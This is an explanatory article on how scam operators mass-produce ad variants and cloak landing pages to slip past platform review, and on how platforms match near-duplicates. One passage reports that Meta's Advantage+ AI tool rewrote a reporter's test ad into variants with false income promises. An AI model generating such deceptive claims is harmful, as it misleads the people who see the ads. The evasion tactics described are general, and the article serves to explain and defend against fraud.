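# Mass-generated content variants and the evasion of automated platform review

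## How platforms review content and what evaders try to change

Online platforms such as Google, Facebook and Instagram check advertisements, posts and linked web pages against written rules that forbid scams and counterfeit goods, among other things. There is too much material for people to read it all, so software makes most of the decisions. The software saves effort by treating similar items alike, so once a platform has judged one picture, it can apply the same judgement to the copies. Operators who want to publish forbidden material have two broad ways to evade review. They can reword or redraw a message until it no longer resembles the version the platform rejected, or they can show the platform's software a harmless page and send everyone else to the real one.

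Generative AI, software that produces text, images or video on request, has made it easier to reword text and redraw images. The *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes scammers who use AI to mass-produce profiles, fabricate images and adapt their lures to new languages and formats. Platforms use much the same technology to catch them. Matt Seitz, who directs the AI Hub at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told the Associated Press (2026) that the volume is already too large for people to manage directly.

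### The path of one advertisement

Take an operator who wants to advertise a fake investment scheme. The operator writes a headline, adds a picture of a well-known banker and supplies a link. The text and picture together are the *creative*. The link leads to the *landing page*, the web page that a user reaches after clicking. The operator may also prepare other versions with new wording or a different banker, and each of these is a *variant*: the look changes and the purpose does not. All the advertisements, accounts and pages that the operator runs for the scheme make up a *campaign*. (Honest advertisers make variants too, to learn which wording sells, so a platform cannot treat variation by itself as a sign of fraud.)

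Review starts automatically when an advertiser submits an ad. Google's *About the ad review process* lists the headline, description, keywords, images, video and destination among the things the company checks, and Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* adds targeting, the audience the advertiser has chosen. Google finishes most reviews within one business day and Meta typically within 24 hours. By the end of 2025, Google was reviewing most new Responsive Search Ads (a text format) instantly, according to *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*, a company post about its use of Gemini AI models.

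The cheapest check compares a new item with ones the platform has already judged. If a new advertisement is a *near-duplicate* of a known one, similar enough that the system treats the two as the same, the platform can apply the old decision. Otherwise classifiers, programs trained on past decisions, estimate how likely the item is to break each rule. Those estimates settle the clear cases, and the rest go to a slower and more expensive review by a large language model or a person. The order differs between systems, but Google's *How automation is used in content moderation* describes this general division of labour: AI modelled on human reviewers' decisions removes what it can, trained staff take the cases that depend on context, and their verdicts become training data for the models. Reviewers also consider the account's history, so the same advertisement may look worse coming from an advertiser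 with past violations.

This design dates back to at least 2011, when Sculley, Otey and colleagues, in *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild*, described a Google system in which automated models decided the high-confidence cases and expert raters reviewed hard ones.

An advertisement that passes review starts to run. If an advertisement fails, Google tells the advertiser which policy it broke, and the advertiser can edit it, which restarts the review. Honest businesses that break a rule by accident need this notice, but scammers also receive it and learn from it.

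Meta may review an approved advertisement again at any time, including while it is live, and warns that its process "may not detect all policy violations". Users can also report what they see, and Google acted on more than four times as many user reports in 2025 as in 2024. But user reports are an unreliable way to catch scams. Meta removed a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated images to find targets for gift-card fraud, and it found that people often mistook the bait for ordinary junk, which they may never report. Fake charities are even harder to catch this way, because donors expect nothing in return and many never learn they were cheated.

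Platforms can penalize more than the single advertisement. Meta may also restrict the business account, Page or user account behind it. Under its *Circumventing systems* policy, Google suspends advertisers without prior warning when it detects that they tried to trick the review process, and they may not advertise with Google again unless an appeal succeeds. A platform weighs money as well as evidence when it sets its ban threshold, which is how sure it must be of fraud before it removes an advertiser.

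### Precision, recall and the errors nobody counts

Suppose 10,000 advertisements arrive in one day. A hundred are variants from the fake investment campaign and 9,900 are legitimate. The platform removes 90.

| | Removed | Left running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 72 | 28 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 18 | 9,882 | 9,900 |
| Total | 90 | 9,910 | 10,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are violations, here 72 out of 90, or 80%. *Recall* is the share of all violations the platform flagged, here 72 out of 100, or 72%. The 18 legitimate advertisements it took down are *false positives*. A platform can usually raise recall by acting on weaker evidence, but it then takes down more legitimate advertisements.

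The error rate depends heavily on the denominator. In the example, a fifth of the removals were mistakes, yet the platform could truthfully say that it had wrongly removed only 0.18% of all advertisements. Meta has published both kinds of figure for its enforcement against ordinary content. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) recalls an earlier finding that Meta had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), covering the first half of 2026, puts enforcement precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was wrong. The figures cover different periods, but they are consistent because most content breaks no rule and is left alone. Mistakes can therefore be a small fraction of all content and still be a noticeable fraction of what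 the platform takes down.

Precision is also easier to measure than recall. A platform can have people review a sample of its removals again; Meta sometimes gives a sample to two people, with a third to break ties. To measure recall, the platform has to find the violations it missed among everything it left up. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 ads still running would contain about three fraudulent ones. Sculley and colleagues had this problem in 2011 and used model scores to help choose their samples, because experts rating a uniform random sample would have spent most of their time on legitimate ads.

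### Why automated review depends on reuse

The most accurate review methods take too many resources to apply to all content. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes enforcing a single rule, a restriction on sexual content, across 400 million ad images that Google had collected over 30 days. Running a large model on all image traffic was impractical even with Google's computing resources. The team therefore discarded repeats and inactive images, concentrated on likely violations, and sent about 400,000 images, one in a thousand, to the model. They then applied each verdict to similar images (a section below explains the clustering and label propagation behind this step).

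Spreading the verdicts doubled the number of advertisements labelled as violations without any further model reviews. The whole pipeline labelled roughly twice as many images as an older model that did not use a language model, with better precision, and it helped prevent more than 15% of the views that image advertisements breaking this rule would have received. Without reusing verdicts, Google could not have applied its better reviewer to this traffic.

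This is where variants do their damage. If the hundred advertisements in the fake investment campaign are near-duplicates, one correct decision removes all of them. If none resembles another closely enough for the system to match them, the platform needs a hundred decisions, and the operator may need only one of them to go wrong. Say that the reviewer catches each variant with a probability of 99%, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one gets through is then

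1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. Real errors are not independent, since variants of one message share features and a reviewer that recognises one may well recognise most of them, so the number is only a rough guide. It does show how a reviewer that looks excellent on single items can still lose to a campaign. Reuse has a cost of its own, too: a wrong verdict spreads to the neighbours as readily as a right one.

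### Changing the content, or changing what the reviewer receives

Google's circumvention policy forbids advertisers to get around enforcement by "creating variations of ads, domains or content" that Google has already disapproved. It also forbids *cloaking*, which means showing harmless content to reviewers, or to the crawlers that fetch pages for them, while showing users something else. Google gives the example of a site that shows Google's crawler clothing for sale but sells guns to everyone else. A page may still change its language or special offers from one visitor to the next, as long as the product stays the same.

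Meta sued an advertiser based in Vietnam who, according to Meta, used cloaking to get past its review and offered steep discounts on brands such as Longchamp in exchange for completing a survey. People who clicked landed on sites that took their card details for goods that never arrived, and then charged them recurring fees.

When a variant gets through, the submitted material contained the forbidden message and the review failed to recognise it. With cloaking, the review may have judged correctly, because the crawler fetched a harmless page, such as a real clothes shop. A better classifier therefore helps against variants, but to detect cloaking the platform has to find out what users receive instead of that page.

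Each method also has a limit that the other lacks, so an operator has good reason to use both. A variant still has to persuade people, and if the operator disguises a fake investment offer too thoroughly, nobody will understand the advertisement. A cloaked landing page can be as blatant as the operator likes, since the reviewer is not supposed to reach it. But cloaking the page does not hide the ad creative, which the platform hosts and can inspect at any time.

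### What the platforms' removal counts leave out

According to Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report*, the company blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion advertisements in 2025, restricted another 4.8 billion, and suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts. Violations most closely associated with scams accounted for 602 million of the blocked or removed advertisements, and scam-related activity for 4 million of the suspended accounts. Meta's figures cover only scams. According to *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026), Meta removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone had reported them. It also took down 10.9 million accounts associated with criminal scam centres.

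None of this measures how much got through. In the example, if 66 of the 72 fraudulent advertisements removed came down before any user complained, the platform can report that it found 92% of them proactively, which is Meta's figure. Its recall is 72%, because it removed 72 of the campaign's 100 variants. If the campaign had 1,000 variants and the platform still removed only 72, the proactive share would still be 92%, but recall would drop to 7.2%. The proactive share leaves out any advertisement that neither the software nor a user flags.

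In its blog post, Google claims to have caught "over 99% of policy-violating ads before they ever served", which sounds like recall. The report includes both that claim and a narrower one, that of the 8.3 billion advertisements Google blocked or removed, it stopped over 99% before anyone saw them. A count of removals can support only the narrower claim, which describes how early Google acted on the violations it found. The under 1% that it did not stop in time could still amount to as many as 83 million advertisements.

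The number of blocked advertisements can rise without a platform catching a larger share of violations. Emarketer's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers* reports that Google blocked 63% more advertisements in 2025 than in 2024 but suspended 36% fewer accounts, down from 39.2 million. Google says that it now enforces its rules at a more granular level and that it cut incorrect suspensions by 80%. That would explain some of the shift, but the number of blocked advertisements would also rise if scammers made more attempts or submitted more variants of each scam. An operator who submits one scam in a thousand versions can add a thousand to the total.

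*Prevalence* would settle the matter. Meta's *Sharing results* defines it as the estimated percentage of times people see violating content. Meta publishes this figure for several harms, including violent and graphic content, which made up 0.20% to 0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. For scam advertisements, Meta gave only the removal total and the 92% in its March 2026 integrity report, and promised fuller data later. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, written in late 2025, observed that no platform publicly reported the prevalence of scams.

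User reports are a poor measure of how common scams are. A Meta spokesman told Reuters that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months (Horwitz and Tham, 2025). That could mean there were fewer scams, but it could also mean that scams had become harder to recognise or that users had given up on reporting them. Users had some reason to give up. According to Platformer's account of internal Meta documents obtained by Reuters, the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of users' valid scam reports in 2023. Meta responded that the leaked documents give a selective view of its work against fraud.

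Outside groups sometimes find content that platform review missed. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian centre that analyses disinformation, is a "trusted flagger" under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that governs how platforms handle illegal content. According to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026), Debunk.org's reports in 2025 led Meta to remove 26,255 Facebook pages linked to fraud, illegal gambling and the impersonation of public authorities. Debunk.org estimates that those pages had about 5.9 million advertisements. Meta says that in the whole year it removed about 13 million scam advertisements only after they were reported. The 5.9 million is a lot for one outside group to have found, although it is the group's own estimate and the two figures probably do not count the same things.

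## How variants are made, from word substitution to generative models

Email spammers needed variants long before social media platforms had advertisements to review, because mail filters also block copies of messages they have already caught. At first, spammers filled in the blanks in a template. Later, programs replaced words with synonyms, and now a generative model can write or draw each version from scratch.

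### Spam templates

In the late 2000s nearly all spam came from botnets, networks of infected computers under one operator's control. The operator sent these computers a template, which they used to compose the messages. *Botnet Judo* (Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) likens such a template to a form letter. Some of the text was fixed, and the computer filled the remaining slots with either random characters or a phrase picked from a list. One template from February 2008 produced messages about the FBI and Facebook, taking the headline from one list and the web address from another.

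A spammer who writes 20 phrases for each of three slots can combine those 60 phrases into 20³ = 8,000 different messages. Each extra message takes practically no effort to produce, and it reads acceptably because a person wrote every phrase in it.

For *Spamcraft* (2009), Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, one of the largest botnets of its day, and collected its templates for almost a year. They counted 94 types of campaign and found only one template that didn't use word lists. Most of the variation, though, was in parts of the message that recipients don't read. For the pharmaceutical spam, which ran for 241 days, they collected almost 70,000 distinct templates but only 10 distinct message bodies. Nearly all the other differences were in the technical headers, and most of those were a serial number that kept rising. The spammers had less freedom to change the body because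 people had to understand it. Storm could not alter images, so recipients got the same one until the operator put a new one in the template.

Templates also leave a regular pattern. Pitsillidis and colleagues built a program that could work out a template from about 1,000 messages and then block virtually everything the botnet later sent from it. In their tests, the program blocked no legitimate mail.

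Other spammers worked with whole sentences. *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* (2005) describes a handful of German web servers that hosted many spam pages, which software had assembled from a large stock of sentences. Each sentence was grammatical German, even if the page as a whole was incoherent.

### Article spinning

Article spinning was a way to mislead search engines. A search engine ranks a page partly by the links that point to it, so someone promoting a site gains by posting articles across the web that link to it. If the articles are identical, the search engine can detect the duplication and discount the links. A spinning program therefore takes one article, often on an unrelated subject, and replaces words and phrases with synonyms. Some programs also rearrange sentences.

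For *DSpin* (2014), Zhang, Wang and Voelker bought a popular program of this kind for $77 a year and extracted its dictionary of about 750,000 synonyms. They had the program rewrite a 482-word article at different strengths. The lightest rewriting kept 84% of the original words and the heaviest kept 35%. Unrelated articles had about 26% of their words in common, so the heaviest version was close to looking like a different article. The program never changed words that were missing from its dictionary, and the researchers later used these words to recognise spun text. The order of the argument also mostly survived, as did the site that the spammer wanted to promote.

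Spinning was very cheap. People who spun articles by hand earned perhaps $2 to $8 an hour, and one seller offered to spin and post 500 articles automatically for $5, or one cent each.

The results read badly. A careless program could turn "Great Britain" into "Good Britain". This hardly mattered, because the articles were meant for search engine crawlers, and spammers posted spun English articles even on German and Japanese wikis. Many spammers did not bother to swap synonyms at all. On 797 wikis that spammers were abusing in December 2012, Zhang and colleagues classified 36% of the valid pages as spun and another 32% as exact duplicates. Synonym swapping works poorly for someone advertising a fake investment scheme, who has to convince a person.

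### What generative models change

With the older methods, a spammer who wanted the variants to differ more had to write more phrases or accept worse prose. A language model largely removes that trade-off because it can change the opening, the argument and the supposed speaker as well as the words, and still produce fluent text.

A field study of legitimate advertising shows how widely generated variants can differ. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) had three language models write advertisements for 20 newspaper articles about travel, culture and cities. The models tailored the texts to men, women, younger adults or older adults in three ways: adjusting the tone, selecting different parts of the article, or adding a theme that the article did not contain. For an article about hiking, a version for men might emphasize endurance, one for women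 the scenery, and one for older readers nostalgia. Including one untailored version, each model produced 13 advertisements per article, for a total of 780. Two such texts can promote the same page but share few phrases, so a synonym dictionary would be little help in connecting them.

Freer rewriting can also change what the advertisement claims. The researchers had GPT-4o score each text for faithfulness to its article. Versions with outside themes averaged 3.26 out of 5, compared with 3.77 for those that only changed the emphasis.

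Pictures, which Storm could not vary, are now about as easy to vary as text. An image model can put a new face in front of a new background, and a speech model can read the same script in another voice. Language is also less of an obstacle. OpenAI found that most of the scammers it caught using ChatGPT gave it fairly simple tasks, such as translation. In one Cambodian operation, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the chatbot translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and the Indonesian-speaking staff who dealt with victims.

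A generative model helps much less with the rest of the scheme. The operator of the fake investment campaign still has to promise implausible returns, and still needs a destination for the link, someone to receive the money and an account to place the advertisement. The operator can replace the last three, but has to register, buy or steal each replacement. Storm's spammers already had to change web addresses often because blacklists caught up with them. When a Reuters reporter bought access to Meta advertising accounts through resellers in 2025, each reseller charged a signup fee of up to $30 plus a commission, far more than the one cent charged for a spun article.

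Operators also reuse these parts. One group that OpenAI banned had created content for at least six fake law firms, which offered to recover money for people who had already lost it to fraud. The group sometimes used the same invented attorney for several firms.

### Honest advertisers do it too

Testing variants is routine in legitimate advertising. Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *AI in disguise*, obtained 73 days of data from Taboola, which places advertisements on news sites such as NBC News and USA Today. The data cover all English-language advertisements active in the summer of 2023, which were seen more than 16.4 billion times. The 7,074 advertisers each ran 43 advertisements across six campaigns on average, and often tested several designs for the same product and landing page at once. During the study period, Taboola launched a free tool that drafts several versions of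 an advertisement from a short description, and 6% of the advertisers had tried it by the end of the period.

Meta wants to take this much further. In May 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a conference in San Francisco that the company would be able to produce "4,000 different versions of your creative" and test which worked best.

In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters tested Meta's rules against get-rich-quick schemes with an advertisement he had made. It showed cash and cryptocurrency raining down on a man at his computer, and invited viewers to earn 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Advantage+, Meta's set of automated advertising tools, generated 10 alternatives with AI. Some showed newly generated people of different ethnicities. One had new text promising a steady weekly income from a "proven system" to viewers "tired of living paycheck to paycheck".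 Meta suggested that Horwitz authorise all 10 so that it could test them and spend the money on whichever did best.

Horwitz declined, partly because some of the new claims were false and Reuters does not allow its reporters to make false statements. Lawyers had cleared the original, which was worded only as a question. The tool had turned the question into a promise, so at least one variant was more deceptive than the original. A platform's verdict on one version may therefore not hold for the next.

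The original began running within 20 minutes and reached more than 20,000 users, dozens of whom asked about the offer. Other advertisers may not have been able to do the same, because Horwitz used resellers whose accounts come from Meta's large Chinese agency partners, and Meta has a person review flagged advertisements from those partners before taking them down. In an early test without that protection, Meta's systems shut down flagged advertisements immediately.

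### How well AI-made advertisements perform

To test whether people click on cheap AI-made variants, Exner and colleagues looked for cases in which an advertiser had started AI-made and human-made images on the same day, in the same campaign and with the same landing page. They found 4,633 such advertisements from 202 advertisers, with about 370 million views (far fewer than the headline figure of 16.4 billion). The click-through rate was 0.76% for the AI-made advertisements and 0.65% for the human-made ones. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers compared only advertisements from the same test, so the AI images did about as well, at a small fraction of the cost.

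The average combines AI images that performed differently. The researchers had five people judge how artificial each image looked. AI images that passed for human work drew more clicks than real human work, while those that looked artificial had no such advantage. The study's image model, Stable Diffusion 2, is long out of date. Newer models produce far fewer artificial-looking images, so these results probably understate what an advertiser can get today. In later experiments, summarised in NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, advertisements made entirely by AI beat both human designs and human designs that AI had modified.

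Professional scammers might not gain as much. In the Taboola data, AI images helped small and inexperienced advertisers most, but lowered click rates for experienced high-volume advertisers that buy visitors cheaply and earn money by showing them more advertisements. Exner and colleagues suspect that these advertisers had already refined their own methods. The same may be true of well-run scam operations.

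El Fraihi and colleagues ran a selection of their advertisements on Meta's platforms in the United Kingdom and found that tailoring the text to an audience did not significantly raise engagement overall. Among people over 55, adapting the tone lowered it. Yet in each of the four groups, the cheapest personalised version cost one to three euro cents less per interaction than the untailored one. The test was small, and Meta's system kept choosing who saw each version, so the researchers do not treat these figures as a measure of how persuasive the texts were.

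The researchers then removed all targeting instructions and let Meta choose the audience. A picture with no text went to an audience that was 63% men. When they added text in a tone meant for women, the share of men fell to 54%. Texts that stressed what might interest young adults raised their share from 41% to 49%. Two of the three approaches aimed at older adults cut their share from 14% to about 8%. So a new wording can change who receives an advertisement even when it does not make anyone more likely to respond. A scammer may find a variant useful just because Meta's system sends it to a new group of people.

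### Bulk production in OpenAI's threat reports

OpenAI publishes reports on users it bans, and several of these users had been mass-producing versions of one message. The clearest cases are political. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a group linked to Rybar, a Russian network, had used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments. Accounts on X and Telegram that seemed to belong to people in different parts of the world then posted them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group, probably in China, that often asked for a set number of short, colloquial comments at a time. It also requested content in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan. A second group posed as Americans from various backgrounds.

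Comments like these have to vary even if no platform checks for duplicates, because the operator wants one opinion to look like that of many people. Commercial spammers do similar things, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines.

OpenAI found that one scam operation, probably in Cambodia, had ChatGPT write cold-call text messages and sent them in bulk to American phone numbers. Another operation in Cambodia used ChatGPT for investment, romance, gambling and police impersonation schemes, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). This second group varied the story as well as the wording, switching whenever another story looked more promising.

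Most of the mass-produced posts that OpenAI traced to the two Chinese groups got little or no engagement. In a batch from the Rybar-linked group, some posts had tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to how popular the posting accounts already were.

These cases show that operators use commercial models to make variants in bulk, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and does not say how many versions of each message it found. It also sees only part of the work, because operators increasingly use several models and tend to fit AI into existing routines, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) notes.

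### What the number of variants tells a reviewer

A large number of variants may be only weak evidence of fraud. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 advertisers are fraudulent, that 80% of the fraudulent ones run more than 40 versions of their advertisements, and that 30% of the honest ones do too. (These numbers are invented, though the Taboola average of 43 advertisements suggests that 30% is not too high.) A rule that flags everyone above 40 would catch 80 fraudulent advertisers and 2,970 honest ones, so 2.6% of the flagged advertisers would be fraudulent, compared with 1% of all advertisers. That difference might justify a closer look but not a ban. The rule would also become less precise as tools like Meta's spread, because more honest advertisers would run more than 40 versions.

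The kind of variation can be better evidence of evasion than the amount. An honest advertiser gains nothing from differences that customers cannot see. Storm's pharmaceutical spam went through tens of thousands of changes to hidden headers but had only 10 message bodies, which would serve no purpose in a sales test. This evidence is most useful against the older methods. A generative model changes the parts that people see, as an honest test does, so a reviewer has little evidence beyond what the advertisement promises, where it leads and who is paying for it.

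## Matching variants to content already judged

After a platform removes one version of the fake investment advertisement, its software can check new advertisements for identical files, shared wording, similar pictures or similar meaning, so that the platform doesn't have to review each new version from scratch. Looser matching finds more variants but also matches more honest advertisements.

### Exact copies and shared wording

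The strictest comparison uses a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that a program computes from a file. Identical files always have the same code, and files that differ by even a comma almost certainly have different ones. The platform keeps the codes of everything it has rejected and looks up the code of each new item. This takes very little computing power and almost never produces a false match, but it finds only exact copies.

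Near copies can be much more common than exact ones. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, among 13,197 prompts people had sent to a chatbot, exact matching flagged 5.81% as duplicates, while matching by overlapping wording flagged 31.32%.

To measure overlap, a program lists every run of, say, three consecutive words in each text. It then divides the number of runs that the two texts share by the number of different runs in both together. This ratio is the *Jaccard similarity*,

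J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is 1 for texts with exactly the same runs and 0 for texts with none in common. The line "This banker earns ten percent every week from home" has seven three-word runs. If a variant says "twelve" instead of "ten", three of those runs change and four stay the same. The two lines now have ten different runs between them, so their similarity is 4/10, or 0.4, even though eight of the nine words match. In a 500-word article, changing one word would leave a similarity of about 0.99. Advertisements are short, so every changed word counts for a lot.

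Enough substitutions have the same effect on a long text. When Zhang and colleagues compared spun articles by their four-word sequences, articles from the same source were 21% to 61% similar. Unrelated articles were 20% similar, so the most heavily spun articles were practically indistinguishable from unrelated ones.

### Finding similar texts without comparing every pair

There are about 80 quadrillion pairs among 400 million items, too many to compare one by one. *MinHash* reduces the work by replacing each text with a short signature. A program converts every run of words in the text into a number and keeps only the smallest. It repeats this with different conversion rules, perhaps 100 times, and the numbers it keeps form the signature. Under any one rule, each distinct run in two texts is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the signatures match at that position only if both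 texts contain that run. The chance of a match at any position therefore equals the Jaccard similarity of the texts.

*Locality-sensitive hashing* uses the signatures to choose which texts to compare. The program splits each signature into b bands of r numbers and compares two texts only if they agree on every number in at least one band. If their similarity is s, they agree throughout a given band with probability s^r, and they fail to do so in all b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b. As *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) derives it, the chance that the program compares them is

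1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

The choice of r and b determines how sharply the method separates similar texts from dissimilar ones:

| Similarity s | 20 bands of 5 | 14 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.7% | 0.09% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 5.3% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 92.4% |
| 0.9 | over 99.99% | 99.96% |

With 20 bands of 5, the program almost certainly compares two texts with a similarity of 0.8 and skips about 95% of pairs at 0.3. The other arrangement comes from *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes how to remove repeated documents from the training data of language models. That arrangement makes far fewer comparisons between unrelated texts but misses about 8% of pairs at 0.8.

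That pipeline then checks each candidate pair, joins the similar ones into clusters, and keeps one document from each cluster. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in the same cluster, even if A and C have little in common. For training data, the worst outcome is losing a useful document, but a platform that extends a rejection to everything in a cluster could take down an honest advertisement that looks nothing like the one it rejected.

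MinHash suits the older kinds of variant. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) uses advertisements made from one template as its example of near-duplicates that this kind of hashing can find and exact matching cannot. Paraphrases are harder to match. In *HaloMark* (2026), the similarity between 200 passages and their altered versions, measured by runs of five characters, averaged 0.86 after light edits and 0.30 after repeated attempts at paraphrasing. With 20 bands of 5, a pair at 0.86 is almost certain to be compared, but a pair at 0.30 has only about a 5% chance, so in most cases the platform would not compare the paraphrase with the original.

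### Similar pictures

For images, platforms can use a *perceptual hash*. Unlike a cryptographic hash, it gives similar codes to pictures that look alike (*Double Down on Defense*, 2026). A common version, pHash, records only the coarse pattern of light and dark, so resizing or compressing a picture hardly changes the code. Meta's PDQ produces a 256-bit code, and companies use it in hash-sharing programmes. Software compares two pictures by counting the bits that differ between their codes.

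The platform has to decide how many differing bits it will tolerate. *Dataset Collections* (2026) checked one such cutoff by hand-labelling 5,000 pairs of medical images, each image paired with its closest match. Within the cutoff, 99% of the pairs were true duplicates, but so were about a quarter of the pairs beyond it. Most of these missed duplicates were not far above the cutoff. A looser cutoff would have caught many of them, but would also have produced more false matches.

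For some alterations, no cutoff works well. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) describe removing duplicates from a collection that ended up with 104 million images. The hashes of cropped or mirrored copies could differ from the original's by as many bits as those of unrelated pictures did. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) also notes that a perceptual hash describes the whole picture, so it cannot be used to detect a component shared by two otherwise different pictures. Matching might therefore miss the same banker's face in front of a new background.

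An attacker can also alter an image in ways that people do not notice, either to stop a harmful image from matching a stored hash or to make a harmless one match. *Media Integrity and Authentication* therefore recommends that a person check matches when the stakes are high. *Double Down on Defense* presents a way to protect hashes produced by neural networks from such attacks without retraining the networks.

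### Similar meaning

An *embedding* is a list of numbers, often hundreds or more, that a neural network computes from a text or picture so that similar items get similar numbers. What counts as similar depends on the network. After removing the near-duplicates that pHash could find, Aubin and colleagues used a network designed to recognise altered copies and found 5.2 million more. Embeddings from general-purpose networks depend more on what a picture shows, so they can match two different photographs of the same object.

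Even very rare errors add up in a large collection. If two unrelated images match once in ten million comparisons, a platform that checks each new image against ten million stored ones should expect an average of one false match per new image. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested image matching at that error rate. The best method recognised 75.5% of altered images, and the best one licensed for commercial use recognised 65%. Most of the false matches came from near-copies in a product catalogue. Such near-copies are common on advertising platforms, because many honest shops sell the same goods with similar pictures.

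Text embeddings have a related problem. Ruellan (2026), in *Tracking What Works*, tried to sort 53,896 malware infections into campaigns by the lure that had fooled each victim, such as a pirated copy of Photoshop. The embeddings instead grouped the lures by brand, putting all the Adobe lures together and all the lures for the game Roblox together, whichever campaign they came from. Version numbers distinguished one software campaign from another but barely changed the embeddings.

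Both problems could affect the investment scam. An advertisement that impersonates a bank may be closer to the bank's real advertisements than to the operator's other scams. A promise of 10% a week may also look much like an offer of 10% a year, although only the first is absurd.

### How Google reuses a verdict

The pipeline that Qiao and colleagues described in 2024 combines several of these methods. From 400 million advertising images, it selects possible violations: images with embeddings close to those of known violations, images from accounts that have broken the rules before, and images that score high on an older, less compute-intensive model. The selection can be loose because a wrong choice at this stage leads only to an unnecessary review.

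The pipeline then drops images that the language model reviewed on earlier days, followed by duplicates within the current batch. It also drops inactive images and those that already have a label. It takes a varied sample of the rest, so that one image can represent each cluster of similar images. This leaves about 400,000 images for the language model to review.

Google's policy experts tested different wordings of the question for the model, such as "Does the image contain sexually suggestive content?", and tuned the best one further. They have to do this only once per policy. The model answers yes or no, and the pipeline copies the answer to stored images similar enough to the reviewed one. It also keeps the reviewed images to label new arrivals the same way. Every new label feeds back into the first step, where a newly found violation can lead to more candidates.

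The doubling of labelled violations and the 15% cut in their views depended heavily on the choice of embedding. Embeddings that connect pictures with text worked better than those that handle only one.

A later Google system can detect a violation without an earlier example of it. Luo, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads*, placed images and written descriptions in the same embedding space. Experts and a language model wrote descriptions of what a policy forbids and of similar things that it allows. The system flags a new image if it matches clearly more descriptions of forbidden content than of permitted content, and lets it through if the reverse is true. Unclear cases go to a language model and, if they remain unclear, to a person.

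In a test on tobacco images, 90.8% of what the new system flagged broke the rule. Of all the violations that it or an older classifier found, the new system caught 63.4% and the older one 48.2%. The two systems therefore overlapped on only about 12% of these violations, so Google would miss many of them if it switched either system off.

Matching against descriptions helps catch variants because a new picture of a cigarette still fits the description "a cigarette." It helps less when the picture is harmless. The fake investment advertisement might show only a banker and a rising chart, which honest advertisers use too.

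### What happens when clusters shrink

If operators vary their advertisements so much that the average cluster shrinks to a tenth of its size, the same traffic needs 4 million reviews instead of 400,000. A platform that can do only 400,000 reviews then covers a tenth of the clusters.

Each review also produces fewer labels. In Google's test, copying the label from each violation the model found led to one more violation on average. If that extra yield also fell to a tenth, ten violations found by the model would produce 11 labels instead of 20.

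This arithmetic is rough because Qiao and colleagues do not give the average cluster size. Much of their reduction also came from discarding inactive and low-risk images, and that part would not change. Google can probably also run more reviews now than in 2024, given that it checks most new text advertisements instantly.

The platform could instead widen the *similarity radius*, the distance within which it treats two items as the same. The clusters would grow again and the number of reviews would fall, but each cluster would also take in more honest advertisements, possibly many more. If honest advertisements were spread evenly through a space of ten dimensions, a radius 10% larger would take in 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as many of them, and a radius twice as large would take in 1,024 times as many. Real advertisements are not spread evenly, so honest businesses whose advertisements resemble a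 popular scam would suffer most of the false positives.

An experiment with Telegram channels shows how uneven the errors can be. For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected posts from 195 public channels during the 2025 conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They added up to 20 channels of their own at a time, using a language model to write posts that spread invented stories. A detector then flagged channels whose posts had unusually similar embeddings, with its cutoff set to catch 80% of the added channels.

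When each added channel pushed its story four times a day, the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the real channels. In the hardest version, where each added channel made one vague claim a day in its own voice, the detector had to wrongly flag 16.6% of the real channels to catch 80% of the added ones. The false positives included about 30% of the channels on alternative geopolitics, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the Israeli channels, though some of these groups were small and only eight channels were Israeli. Most of the false positives were channels that repeat the same sources as one another. In advertising, the equivalent might be resellers and franchisees who all use the manufacturer's text and pictures.

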